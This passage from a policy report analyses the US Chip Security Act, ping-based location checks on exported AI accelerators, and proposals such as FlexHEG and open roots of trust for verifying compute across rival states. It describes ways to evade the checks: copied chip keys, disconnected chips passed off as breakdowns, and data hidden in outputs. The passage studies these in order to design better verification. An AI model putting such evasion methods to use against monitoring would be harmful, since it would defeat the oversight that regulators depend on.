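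Negotiators then had to reconcile the House's defence bill with the Senate committee's. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still being considered for inclusion. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

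As of 9 December 2026, the Act was part of a negotiated bill but not yet law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill that day. Both chambers then had to pass it and the president had to sign it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described Congress as on track to pass the bill within days.

Early news reports describe the final version of the Chip Security Act only in general terms and do not show whether the June version's deadlines, waiver and limits survived. These terms may have changed, as a companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, did between the Senate's April version and the negotiated text. A company preparing for the Act should treat the June terms as provisional until it has compared them with the enacted section.

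### From a required method to a required result

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has diverted it | The same as in March |
| How far the duty extends | As far as current techniques allow | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as the Commerce Department's own recommendations support |
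| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |

The May 2025 bill would have required vendors to "outfit" each chip with a mechanism that verified its location, so an annual count by an auditor would probably not have been enough. The later versions instead require a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". In the June amendment, that means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Commerce Department names. An auditor who finds the chip in its approved data centre has shown that it was not diverted, and this needs no technology on the chip. Congress therefore moved from prescribing a kind of evidence towards a performance criterion with a list of examples attached.

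The June amendment substantially limited what the Commerce Department could require. The department would first recommend mechanisms that are effective, technically feasible, cost-effective and consistent with American technological leadership. It could then require mechanisms only to the extent consistent with those recommendations. If it found that no mechanism met all of these tests, it could require little.

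All three versions also limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A method that a vendor perfects six months later would probably have to wait for a second round of requirements, and that round has become weaker too. The May 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department one year to study further mechanisms and then two years to require any it judged appropriate. The June amendment gives it two years for the first study, after which it "may" require improvements but does not have to.

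The June list of study subjects also omits two that were included in May 2025: "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functioning of illegally acquired chips. The department could still study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Workload verification was the part of the bill closest to the running example, in which a regulator wants to know whether a safety evaluation ran. Without it, the Act gives a compute regulator some evidence about the location of hardware but almost none about software.

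The May 2025 bill required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The June amendment lets the Commerce Department decide whether to require reporting, but the duty could be broader, applying whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Licence holders would then have to report a chip that had merely stopped responding, if they still had no response after a reasonable time for checks and repairs.

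### The mechanisms in the June amendment

The U.S. House of Representatives amendment names three mechanisms and leaves room for others.

| Mechanism | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit or inventory at the approved site | An auditor counts the accelerators in a data centre once a year | Staff can prepare for a visit they expect |
| Periodic statement by a reliable company | An American cloud company declares that it can account for all its chips abroad | The company reports on itself |
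| Ping-based location verification | A trusted server times a signed reply from the chip | Delays make the result vague, and a copied key makes it false |
| Another mechanism, or a combination | Inspectors arrive unannounced and test a sample of chips | The Commerce Department must first accept it |

The "attestation" in the amendment is a statement signed by a company officer, not a machine's report. An American company or its subsidiary would have to certify verifiably that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The department could also accept statements from other companies that it considers reliable. It is unclear whether those companies would have to meet the same conditions, which mention only American companies and their subsidiaries. A final rule would have to settle this, because the answer determines whether a well-run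 Japanese or Emirati provider can use the cheapest mechanism.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, makes a sound objection to the word "periodic": an operator that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive, so inspections have to be random or at very short notice. The wording allows unannounced visits but does not require them. The smuggling case described earlier, in which the defendants allegedly prepared thousands of replica servers for inspection, suggests that counting servers would be a poor check even if done every month.

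An inspector who makes chips answer a cryptographic challenge can learn a good deal from a small sample. If a fraction *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately

*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

Suppose an operator has diverted 100 of 10,000 accelerators and put replicas in their place. A test of 100 chips has a 63% chance of finding a replica, and a test of 300 has a 95% chance. The inspector has to choose the sample, and the operator must have no time to borrow genuine chips from another site.

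### Deadlines, variation and waiver

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and the June deadlines were in it, the timetable would be as follows.

| Step | Time after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms that the Commerce Department plans to propose | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement in force | One year | 20 December 2027 |
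| First study of improvements | Two years | 20 December 2028 |
| Any improved mechanisms | Two years after the study | 20 December 2030 |

The report would cover mechanisms, costs and incentives, and would have to include a roadmap. The department would have only 60 days between the report and the draft regulations, and 95 days between the draft and the final rule. If it allowed 60 days for public comments, it would have five weeks to read them, revise the rule and get other departments to agree. Rehman points out that these dates are deadlines, so the department could start earlier. But vendors will probably have released several more generations of accelerators by late 2030, and the improved mechanisms would apply only to chips exported after the new requirement took effect.

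The department could vary the mechanisms by region and by company, according to the risk of diversion. It might accept an annual statement from an American cloud company with a data centre in Norway, and demand pings and unannounced inspections from a new reseller in Malaysia. This would send scarce inspectors where they are most needed. It would also give smugglers a reason to order through the places with the lightest requirements, so the department would have to revise its risk ratings often. A chip going from Norway to Malaysia should have to meet the department's requirements for Malaysia before it moves.

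The amendment also lets the Commerce Department waive any requirement of the Act. The department would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that existing export powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips outside the Act. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions look demanding, but the waiver has no expiry date and does not need congressional approval. A legislature that wanted a temporary waiver could set a time limit, like the one-year cap on postponements in the earlier draft clause on hardware generations.

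### The limits on the Commerce Department

Three of the June limits matter most to the design of a mechanism. The Act would not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions. It also would not direct the department to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

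Each limit is a rule of interpretation under which nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the department to take these steps. This wording removes any duty to take them, but it doesn't plainly forbid the department from doing so under its other export powers, which the amendment leaves in place. A vendor that wanted a firm guarantee against kill switches would need a clause that the department "may not require" them.

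The limit on hardware changes can speed deployment, because a mechanism that runs in software or firmware can reach customers within months, while a new circuit has to wait for a new chip generation. But such a mechanism depends on the keys and protections the chip already has. Tang and Tran noted that NVIDIA's existing location software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. The company might therefore have to adapt it for Hopper or persuade the department to accept audits for older chips.

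The exemption for the United States makes sense in a law against smuggling, but it would leave a compute regulator with little information about American providers, which operate much of the world's AI hardware. The amendment also excludes central processors, most network switches, and any chip that its vendor neither designs nor markets for data centres. An American regulator that wanted a national count of accelerators would need a separate chip registry. For exported chips, the amendment authorises the Commerce Department to record each chip's location and current user, and to demand the information it needs from almost anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards them.

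### How a ping limits distance

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number. The amendment calls this server a landmark server. The chip signs the number and returns it, as in attestation, and the server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

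If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *vt*/2.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip leaves at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre, and within 1,500 km by any route.

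| Round trip | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

The fibre figure is a reasonable assumption for most data centres, but radio links and newer hollow fibres carry signals faster, at close to the speed of light. A rule that may lead to penalties should state which figure applies.

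Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out China whether or not the signal went by ordinary fibre. Myanmar, which is also under a US arms embargo, begins about 1,100 km away, so the same reply rules it out only if the signal did go by ordinary fibre.

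Delay makes the result less precise because the server cannot distinguish a slow reply from a distant one. Cables rarely follow a straight line, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If these delays add up to *q*, the measured time is

*t* = 2*d*/*v* + *q*,

where *d* is now the chip's true distance. The calculated maximum is then too large by *vq*/2, or 100 km for every millisecond of delay on the fibre assumption. The Kuala Lumpur chip could in principle reply in 3 milliseconds. With 22 milliseconds of delay its reply takes 25, and the server can no longer rule out Hainan even though the chip has never left Malaysia.

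Subtracting the usual signing time would be risky, because if someone found a way to sign faster than expected, the server would calculate a maximum below the true distance. It is safer to send many pings and keep the fastest reply, because each valid reply sets its own limit and temporary congestion affects only some of them. The department could also use more servers. The chip must be where the ranges of all the servers that receive a timely reply overlap, and this area is usually much smaller than any single range. A server close to the data centre gives the most precise result, but someone has to pay for it, protect it and confirm its location.

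### How a smuggler could respond

A smuggler can't make a chip in China look closer by forwarding messages through Malaysia, because the chip itself has to sign the reply. The message still has to travel to China and back, and forwarding adds delay. This makes the check much harder to fool than one based on internet addresses, which a customer can easily disguise. Delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a slow reply should lead to further checks and is not evidence of guilt.

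Someone who copied the chip's private key could answer pings from a laptop beside the Singapore server while the chip ran in China. The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted server processors rather than the key inside an accelerator, and a smuggler would have to extract a different key from every chip. Ping-based verification is therefore much stronger against the smuggling of large shipments than of a handful of chips. For the same reason, pings are more dependable for counting a fleet than attestation is for a single evaluation, where one forged report may be enough to deceive the verifier.

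The simplest way to evade location verification is to disconnect the chip. It would stop responding to checks but, without a kill switch, would keep working. The exporter or operator would have to explain why it stopped responding, and investigators could trace the sale and block the buyer's next order. In the earlier repair example, a provider with 10,000 accelerators would replace about 17 a week. Losing contact with 500 chips in one week would stand out, but an operator that diverted two a week could pass them off as breakdowns. To detect this, the department would have to compare the chips that stopped responding with the manufacturer's record of returns.

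A ping also can't identify who is using the chip. An accelerator in Kuala Lumpur would pass every location check even if a company in China were renting it over the internet. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this through customer checks and licences, and a location mechanism adds little to those measures.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled NVIDIA's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview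 in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

Neither statement is strong evidence by itself. The association's members would have to pay for the mechanisms and might lose sales. Foster supports the bill and was describing a private conversation. But NVIDIA already has software that checks which country a chip is in, which independently supports the narrow claim that it can build a location check. The association's objection is also hard to apply to the whole bill, because one permitted mechanism is an on-site inventory, which companies have long carried out.

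The two sides may mean different things by "feasible". Engineers can make a chip sign a message and can time its reply. Running such checks across many countries with few false alarms is harder when operators face penalties for failed checks. If exporters checked a million accelerators abroad each week and 0.1% failed for harmless reasons, there would be 1,000 false alarms to explain every week. BIS, the bureau that would receive the reports, already has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar.

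A trial could answer most of the remaining questions. The department could ask vendors to run pings for three months at data centres in several countries, while independent engineers record the delays, the false alarms and the time staff spend on them. It could also hire a team to try to defeat the check. The June amendment requires consultation and a study but no trial, though 210 days would be enough for one if the department started promptly. The department's final rule could then replace the vague test of "reliable verification" with numbers, such as the maximum distance, the interval between checks and the time allowed to repair a chip that stops responding.

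### Cybersecurity and privacy

NVIDIA's public argument has focused on security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile states weaknesses to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American proposals for tracking chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Foreign customers might therefore avoid American chips over a feature that Congress had only discussed.

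The usual reply is that a ping gives nobody control over the chip. The chip signs a number and returns it, and the server doesn't need to be able to read the customer's data, change the firmware or stop the machine. This answers the objection to kill switches, but not every security concern. Any program that handles messages from outside can contain a flaw, and some operators keep their most sensitive clusters off the internet. The vendor would also distribute the program to many chips at once, so anyone who stole the vendor's firmware signing key could distribute malicious firmware the same way.

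Good design can reduce these risks. A separate machine at the edge of the data centre could pass on the messages so that the accelerators never connect directly to the internet, though this would add a little delay. The vendor could keep the program small and publish it for review. For a disconnected cluster, the department could accept unannounced inspections instead, because the June amendment doesn't make pings compulsory. The amendment also requires the department to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only when it considers improved mechanisms. For the first round of requirements, the main protection is the rule that nothing in the Act directs the department to "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

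The privacy objection to the ping is weaker than the objection to the records behind it. The ping locates a chip only to within several hundred kilometres, which reveals less than the address on an export licence. But a government database with the location and user of every exported accelerator would show how much computing power each foreign company has and when it expands, which would be valuable to competitors and spies. The June amendment would apply the confidentiality rules of US export law, which restrict public release of company information. It would also require draft regulations to explain how the system could work in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws. Neither provision would limit what the US government itself could learn from the records.

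The department could collect less data if the landmark server reported only whether a chip was within its permitted area, and an independent operator kept the exact times and released them only when a check failed. That would satisfy many commercial customers. Some would still worry, with some reason, that a location check would lead to further controls, because the June amendment lets the department add mechanisms later and does not prohibit a kill switch. A clear prohibition would do little harm to the anti-smuggling programme, since the ping works without a kill switch, and NVIDIA's salespeople could point to it when selling to foreign buyers.

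## Recognition between states that distrust each other's hardware

A foreign government that buys American chips may fear a hidden control inside them. If it also has to rely on reports from those chips, it depends on an American company for everything it needs to check them. NVIDIA certifies the device keys, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. The US government has authority over NVIDIA and could in principle order it to certify a false key or approve altered firmware, and the resulting reports would pass every check. Washington could also forbid NVIDIA to send updates to a country under sanctions, whose verifiers would then reject good machines. The Chinese government could do the same through Huawei. There is no public evidence that either government has done this with an AI accelerator, but a state negotiating with a rival has to plan for it.

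Each state's doubts depend on who made the chips and where they are.

| Chips and location | What the United States might doubt | What China might doubt |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips in an American data centre | Whether the provider tampered with them | Whether the US government arranged false reports |
| NVIDIA chips in a Chinese data centre | Whether the operator forged the reports, perhaps with state help | Whether the chips can leak data or stop on command |
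| Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre | Whether the Chinese government arranged false reports | Whether the provider tampered with them |

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will release a powerful model before it passes the safety evaluation in the running example. Even if an American regulator recognised NVIDIA's scheme for good reasons and applied it honestly, China would still receive a report from a machine whose manufacturer, operator and user all answer to the US government.

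### China's questions to NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip and provide supporting documents, Fortune (2025) reported. In its official statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and asserted that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. The summons came weeks after Washington reversed a ban on exporting the H20, and it put the chip's sales in doubt again, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

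NVIDIA denied the allegation, and a few days later published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages and that researchers found to have serious flaws. It also rejects a comparison with software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software and controls it. These are good arguments against building a kill switch, but they don't give China a way to check whether NVIDIA has built one.

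China also could not settle the matter by examining an H20. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford University report, explains that a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory could in theory photograph one layer under a microscope, strip it off and repeat. Even if the laboratory found nothing wrong, the result would apply only to the destroyed chip, because no known method can prove that two chips are identical.

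China has increasingly chosen to replace foreign chips. News reports in November 2025 described official guidance that data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete should remove foreign ones. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, described a draft five-year plan for a national network in which 80% of the technology would be domestic. Besides security, China is motivated by wanting its own chip industry and being unable to count on American supplies. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, report that the latest US restrictions are pushing Chinese firms further towards domestic alternatives. An agreement that relied on NVIDIA's keys would therefore cover a shrinking share of China's computing.

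### Certificates, joint tests and separate checks

States can respond to this distrust in three ways, which differ in how much each side takes on trust.

| Method | What happens | What a state still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | One state certifies a chip and the other accepts the certificate | The other state's laboratory and certifying body |
| Joint testing | Engineers from both states test the same samples together | That the samples match the chips in use |
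| Independent verification | Each state tests hardware and checks reports with its own staff and tools | The manufacturer's keys and reference values, unless the state has a substitute |

The last method is easy to overestimate. A Chinese laboratory that ran its own verifier would still be comparing NVIDIA's signatures with NVIDIA's certificates.

The main example of mutual recognition is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers certificates issued under the evaluation method described earlier. The Common Criteria website divides the members into countries that issue certificates, such as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan, and countries that only accept them. China and Russia are not members.

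Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) generally recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, plus requirements for fixing flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. This limit dates from September 2014; the previous arrangement's limit was EAL4. Members also recognise certificates based strictly on a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that experts from several countries write together. Such certificates can include tests up to EAL4.

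The EAL2 limit on recognition is awkward for compute regulation because at that level the laboratory tests whether a product resists an attacker with "basic" skill and equipment. Makers of smart card chips usually have them tested against "high" attack potential. If a French laboratory showed that an accelerator protects its signing key from an operator with expensive tools, Japan would have to recognise only the EAL2 part of that result and would need its own evidence for the rest. Members may also refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

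A group of European states went further under the SOG-IS (2010) agreement. They recognised certificates up to EAL4 for most products, and higher levels in a few technical domains, such as smart cards, where their laboratories had worked out common attack methods. EUCC has since taken over this role inside the EU. High-level recognition has therefore worked among close partners and for narrow types of product, and the United States and China would start without either advantage.

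Britain's experience with Huawei shows how hard it is for a state to check foreign equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared British staff examined the source code of its network equipment, and from 2014 a government-led board supervised the work. The staff found many defects, but for years they could not confirm that the code they read was the code running on British networks. In 2020 American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and the British government concluded that it could no longer manage the risk. It ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

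An agreement on AI compute should let each side rebuild the firmware from source and get the same hash. A change of design or supplier should trigger a new inspection before the hardware produces any more evidence.

### Inspecting hardware and code together

Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly inspect the important hardware and code, then monitor the hardware so that neither state can alter it unnoticed. Their plan uses cryptographic commitments, in which the owner of a private record, such as a model or a set of test questions, publishes a hash of that record. The hash does not reveal the record, but the owner can't later substitute a different record.

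In the running example, the state that hosts the developer first lets the other state inspect the data centre. The developer runs the evaluation there, and the hardware publishes commitments to the model, the questions and the score. The host then sends the encrypted records to a second data centre in neutral territory, which both states have inspected. Machines there recompute the hashes to confirm that the records are the originals. They run any further tests the inspecting state has supplied, including secret ones, then release the result and delete everything else. This keeps the host's model and the inspecting state's questions secret.

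The commitments could come from confidential computing, which leading accelerators already support, but then both states would have to trust the accelerator's maker. They could also come from devices on the network cables that hash all the traffic. Such a device can be simple enough to build in an older factory, where both states could watch its production or examine the finished chip. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and deploy such hardware in as little as several months of focused work, while a new feature inside an accelerator would take years. If the two states cannot agree on one device, each could attach its own to the same cable. The devices should produce identical commitments, and any mismatch would alert both sides. Only the host's device would keep a copy of the data.

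A network device is useful only if all the traffic goes through it. Inspectors would have to compare the building with its plans, identify every machine and cable, and look for hidden transmitters. They would then monitor the entrances and return for repairs, random checks and any visit the inspecting state demanded. Cameras and other sensors could cover the time between visits, but they can also leak secrets. Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can expose data a chip is processing, so the inspecting state should receive only averages.

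Even with all this in place, the host could hide information in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where it would look like noise. Because the neutral data centre can be small, the two states could buy its accelerators at random through ordinary dealers, so that no manufacturer would know which chips to alter. That would not help if every chip of that model had the same backdoor. Inspectors could also destroy some of the machines to examine them, but if one of 20 servers is altered and they take apart ten, they will miss it half the time.

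Many parts of a verification system already exist, including confidential computing, encrypted networks and the monitoring equipment that nuclear inspectors use. Harack and colleagues know of no complete system that meets their standard. They expect that states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. That timeline seems technically plausible, but it assumes that rival militaries would let each other's engineers into their most valuable data centres.

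### Enclosures from a chip to a building

States have to decide where to draw the boundary they inspect and monitor. A small enclosure contains less to search, but a large one has fewer connections to monitor per chip.

| Enclosure | Contents | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single accelerator | One chip and a processor that monitors it | The protection travels with the chip | The monitor has to keep up with the chip |
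| Pod | Dozens to hundreds of linked accelerators | Matches the unit that trains or runs a large model | Every repair opens the enclosure |
| Container | One or more pods in a shipping container | The host can keep its location secret | Sensor data may reveal the location |
| Data centre | A whole building | Inspectors can use established methods | There is a great deal to search |

Hashing the data that leaves a pod is more practical than hashing the data that leaves a single chip. Two B300 accelerators in Yin and Wang's test exchanged 510 gigabytes per second, and a device that hashed all of that traffic would need to be nearly as advanced as the accelerators, which would make it too complex to inspect. Much less data leaves a pod that is only running a finished model. If the pod produced a million tokens per second at four bytes each, its output would be 4 megabytes per second, more than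 100,000 times less than the traffic between the two accelerators. A simple gateway made with older technology could easily hash that. Training spread across many pods would produce far more traffic between them, so the method suits evaluations and everyday use better than the largest training runs.

The container is for armed forces, which will not tell a rival where their computers are. Engineers from both states would inspect it in a shared facility and seal it, and the host would then take it to a secret location while its sensors kept reporting that nobody had opened it. Both sides have to inspect it at the same time, because otherwise the last to handle it could alter it. Harack and colleagues warn that a rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, note exactly when each container's sensors registered it, and work out where the containers are. Shielding and less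 precise sensors would reduce this risk. The same researchers call the container highly speculative, and nobody appears to have built one for this purpose.

NVIDIA's 72-accelerator rack is already about the size of a pod, but NVIDIA's own keys secure it. A rival state would want a second boundary around the rack, with a gateway and seals that it had inspected itself.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

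The smallest enclosure is the sealed case described earlier, which holds an accelerator and a second processor. Ansari summarises this proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The second chip, the "guarantee processor", would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, where it could monitor every instruction and all data going in or out. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign claims about both. Because its count would include all the accelerator's work, it could also support a negative claim, for example that the accelerator did no training in March.

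If the guarantee processor controls every connection, a hidden function in the accelerator can send data out only through that processor. China might then accept reports about an American accelerator without trusting NVIDIA. It would still have to trust the guarantee processor's circuits and software, the sealed case and whoever approves updates. The processor would also have to detect suspicious data, which is difficult if the accelerator can disguise that data as ordinary output.

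Nobody has fabricated a complete FlexHEG accelerator. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. No published work has measured how an accelerator's speed changes when all its traffic passes through another processor.

Some versions would do more than provide evidence: the guarantee processor could block a large training job unless a majority of a group of governments had approved a licence for it. This shared kill switch might be less alarming than one the United States controlled alone, but a state in the minority could still lose the use of its own chips. A version that only records and signs evidence would be much easier to negotiate.

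### Open roots of trust

FlexHEG's designers recommend basing the guarantee processor on an open root of trust, whose circuit description and firmware anyone can read. The two main candidates are OpenTitan and Caliptra. OpenTitan is a complete security chip. Google and partners began the project in 2019, the non-profit company lowRISC leads its development, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production versions in 2025. Caliptra is a block that a company builds into a larger chip, and its backers released the first full version in 2024.

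An open design lets Chinese and American engineers study the same circuits and look for the same flaws. They don't have to take a vendor's description on trust, but they still have to trust the factory, which could add circuits that are not in the published files. Some parts, such as memory cells and analogue circuits, also usually come from the factory's own confidential designs. Somebody also has to certify each chip's key. If NVIDIA built Caliptra into an accelerator and certified the keys itself, a foreign state would know more about the design but would still depend on NVIDIA to confirm each chip's identity.

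Two states could reduce this dependence by using two roots of trust. Each would make its own security chip in its own factory, and both chips would have to sign every report. Suppose each state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival can forge signatures from a given root. If the two risks were independent, the chance that the rival could forge both signatures would be 1%. In practice the risks would overlap, because a rival that could forge one signature might use the same flaw to forge the other, so the two chips should not share a design. Both chips would also need to measure the accelerator directly, since two valid signatures on the same false measurement add no assurance. Because every report would need both signatures, either state could block the other's evidence by letting its own chip fail.

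### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari's April 2026 paper compares these ideas with others on a single scale. It reviews the literature on compute governance from 2022 to 2026, merges overlapping proposals and identifies 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Where sources disagreed about a mechanism, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

| Rating | Test | Examples |
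|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | Billing records, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to a product | Training that starts only after several governments sign |

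Ansari then judges how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty with many members, and industry self-regulation. A domestic regulator can begin with billing records, customer checks and the power to cut off access, all of which are near-term or better. A treaty instead needs a core of on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG records, hardware off-switches, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four require R&D. In proof of training, for instance, a developer saves copies of the model as it learns, and an inspector later repeats selected stretches of the training to check whether they lead from one copy to the next, but nobody has a secure and efficient version for the largest models.

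The mismatch matters more because time may be short. By the estimate given earlier, new chip features could take up to eight years to become widespread. States can impose them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. China's move to domestic chips makes the earlier date more plausible. It also strengthens the case for network devices and inspected enclosures, which depend less on chip companies' cooperation.

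Ansari alone assigned the ratings from published work, without an expert panel or independent review, and acknowledges that secret work in companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Some ratings already need adjusting. Ansari rated attestation of AI workloads "requires R&D" largely because it was limited to one accelerator, and NVIDIA has since removed that limit. "Near-term" is now a fairer rating for a cooperative provider, but the original still holds against a state that controls the building, because of the physical attacks on server processors. Location checks were probably always closer to ready than their rating indicated, given the software NVIDIA already had.

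At least one of the paper's assumptions now looks too optimistic. Ansari expected secure start-up and signed firmware to deal with most cheating by ordinary companies, which would rarely attack the hardware itself. A month later Shen and Qin published their software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors.

### A draft clause on foreign evidence

A regulator can accept some foreign hardware before resolving all of this. The hypothetical clause below uses the earlier scale, in which Level 4 covers treaties and assumes the provider has a state's resources.

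> (1) The regulator may accept a foreign certificate at Levels 1 and 2 if the issuing state accepts equivalent certificates in return. (2) At Level 3, the regulator's own laboratory, or a joint one, must also repeat the tests of resistance to physical attack. (3) At Level 4, evidence does not count if it depends only on keys, firmware or reference values from a company under the authority of the state being checked. A device or inspection that the regulator has verified for itself must also support it. (4) If a foreign government stops a manufacturer from supplying certificates or reference values, the existing ones remain valid for 90 days.

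Suppose a French regulator is checking a French provider that uses NVIDIA accelerators. Paragraph 3 does not apply, because France is not checking the United States. The regulator can use NVIDIA's scheme once a laboratory has repeated the physical tests. If China were checking an American data centre under a treaty, the scheme's reports would need support from a network device or a sealed enclosure that Chinese engineers had inspected. To check Huawei chips in China, the United States would likewise need a device or enclosure that American engineers had inspected.

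Paragraph 4 gives providers 90 days to find other evidence after a political dispute. But if researchers found a serious flaw during that time, the manufacturer could not legally send the new reference values, and the regulator would have to either accept reports from vulnerable machines or reject every machine of that type.

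## The argument for fixed specifications and its objections

All the draft clauses so far tell providers which evidence to submit. A legislature could instead pass a much shorter law that makes providers support their claims and lets them decide how. The argument for having the regulator fix the evidence has four premises:

1. Providers' own reports are not enough.
2. Providers that may choose their evidence will choose something cheap, or something that nobody can compare with other providers' evidence.
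3. A regulator can choose better and keep its choice current.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

### Whether providers' own reports are enough

Companies in the chip business break rules when enough money is at stake. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), congressional testimony by the head of BIS, cites a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over illegal exports of chip design software, and the criminal case over diverted AI servers. But these are all export cases, and none involves a compute provider giving an AI regulator a false figure.

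The main objection to the first premise is that most regulation runs on self-reporting backed by penalties, as with tax returns. AI companies have also been fairly cooperative. Bernabei and colleagues note that the largest American developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international agency to verify compute. Those statements date from 2023, however, and committed the companies to little.

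Whether penalties are enough depends on the chance of detection. If a provider gains *G* from a false report, and the regulator detects it with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*, honesty pays only when

*pF* > *G*.

Suppose a false report would let a company release a model three months early, and that the early release is worth $200 million. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of just over $400 million would deter the false report. With a 5% chance, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. An auditor can check a count of accelerators against invoices and electricity bills, so a false count has a reasonable chance of being detected, but an altered evaluation score leaves no trace in the accounts. The premise is therefore strong for claims about software and fairly weak for claims about how much hardware a company owns.

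### What providers would choose

No AI regulator appears to have let providers choose their own evidence under a binding rule, so the second premise is a prediction. A British consultation gives a hint of what might happen.

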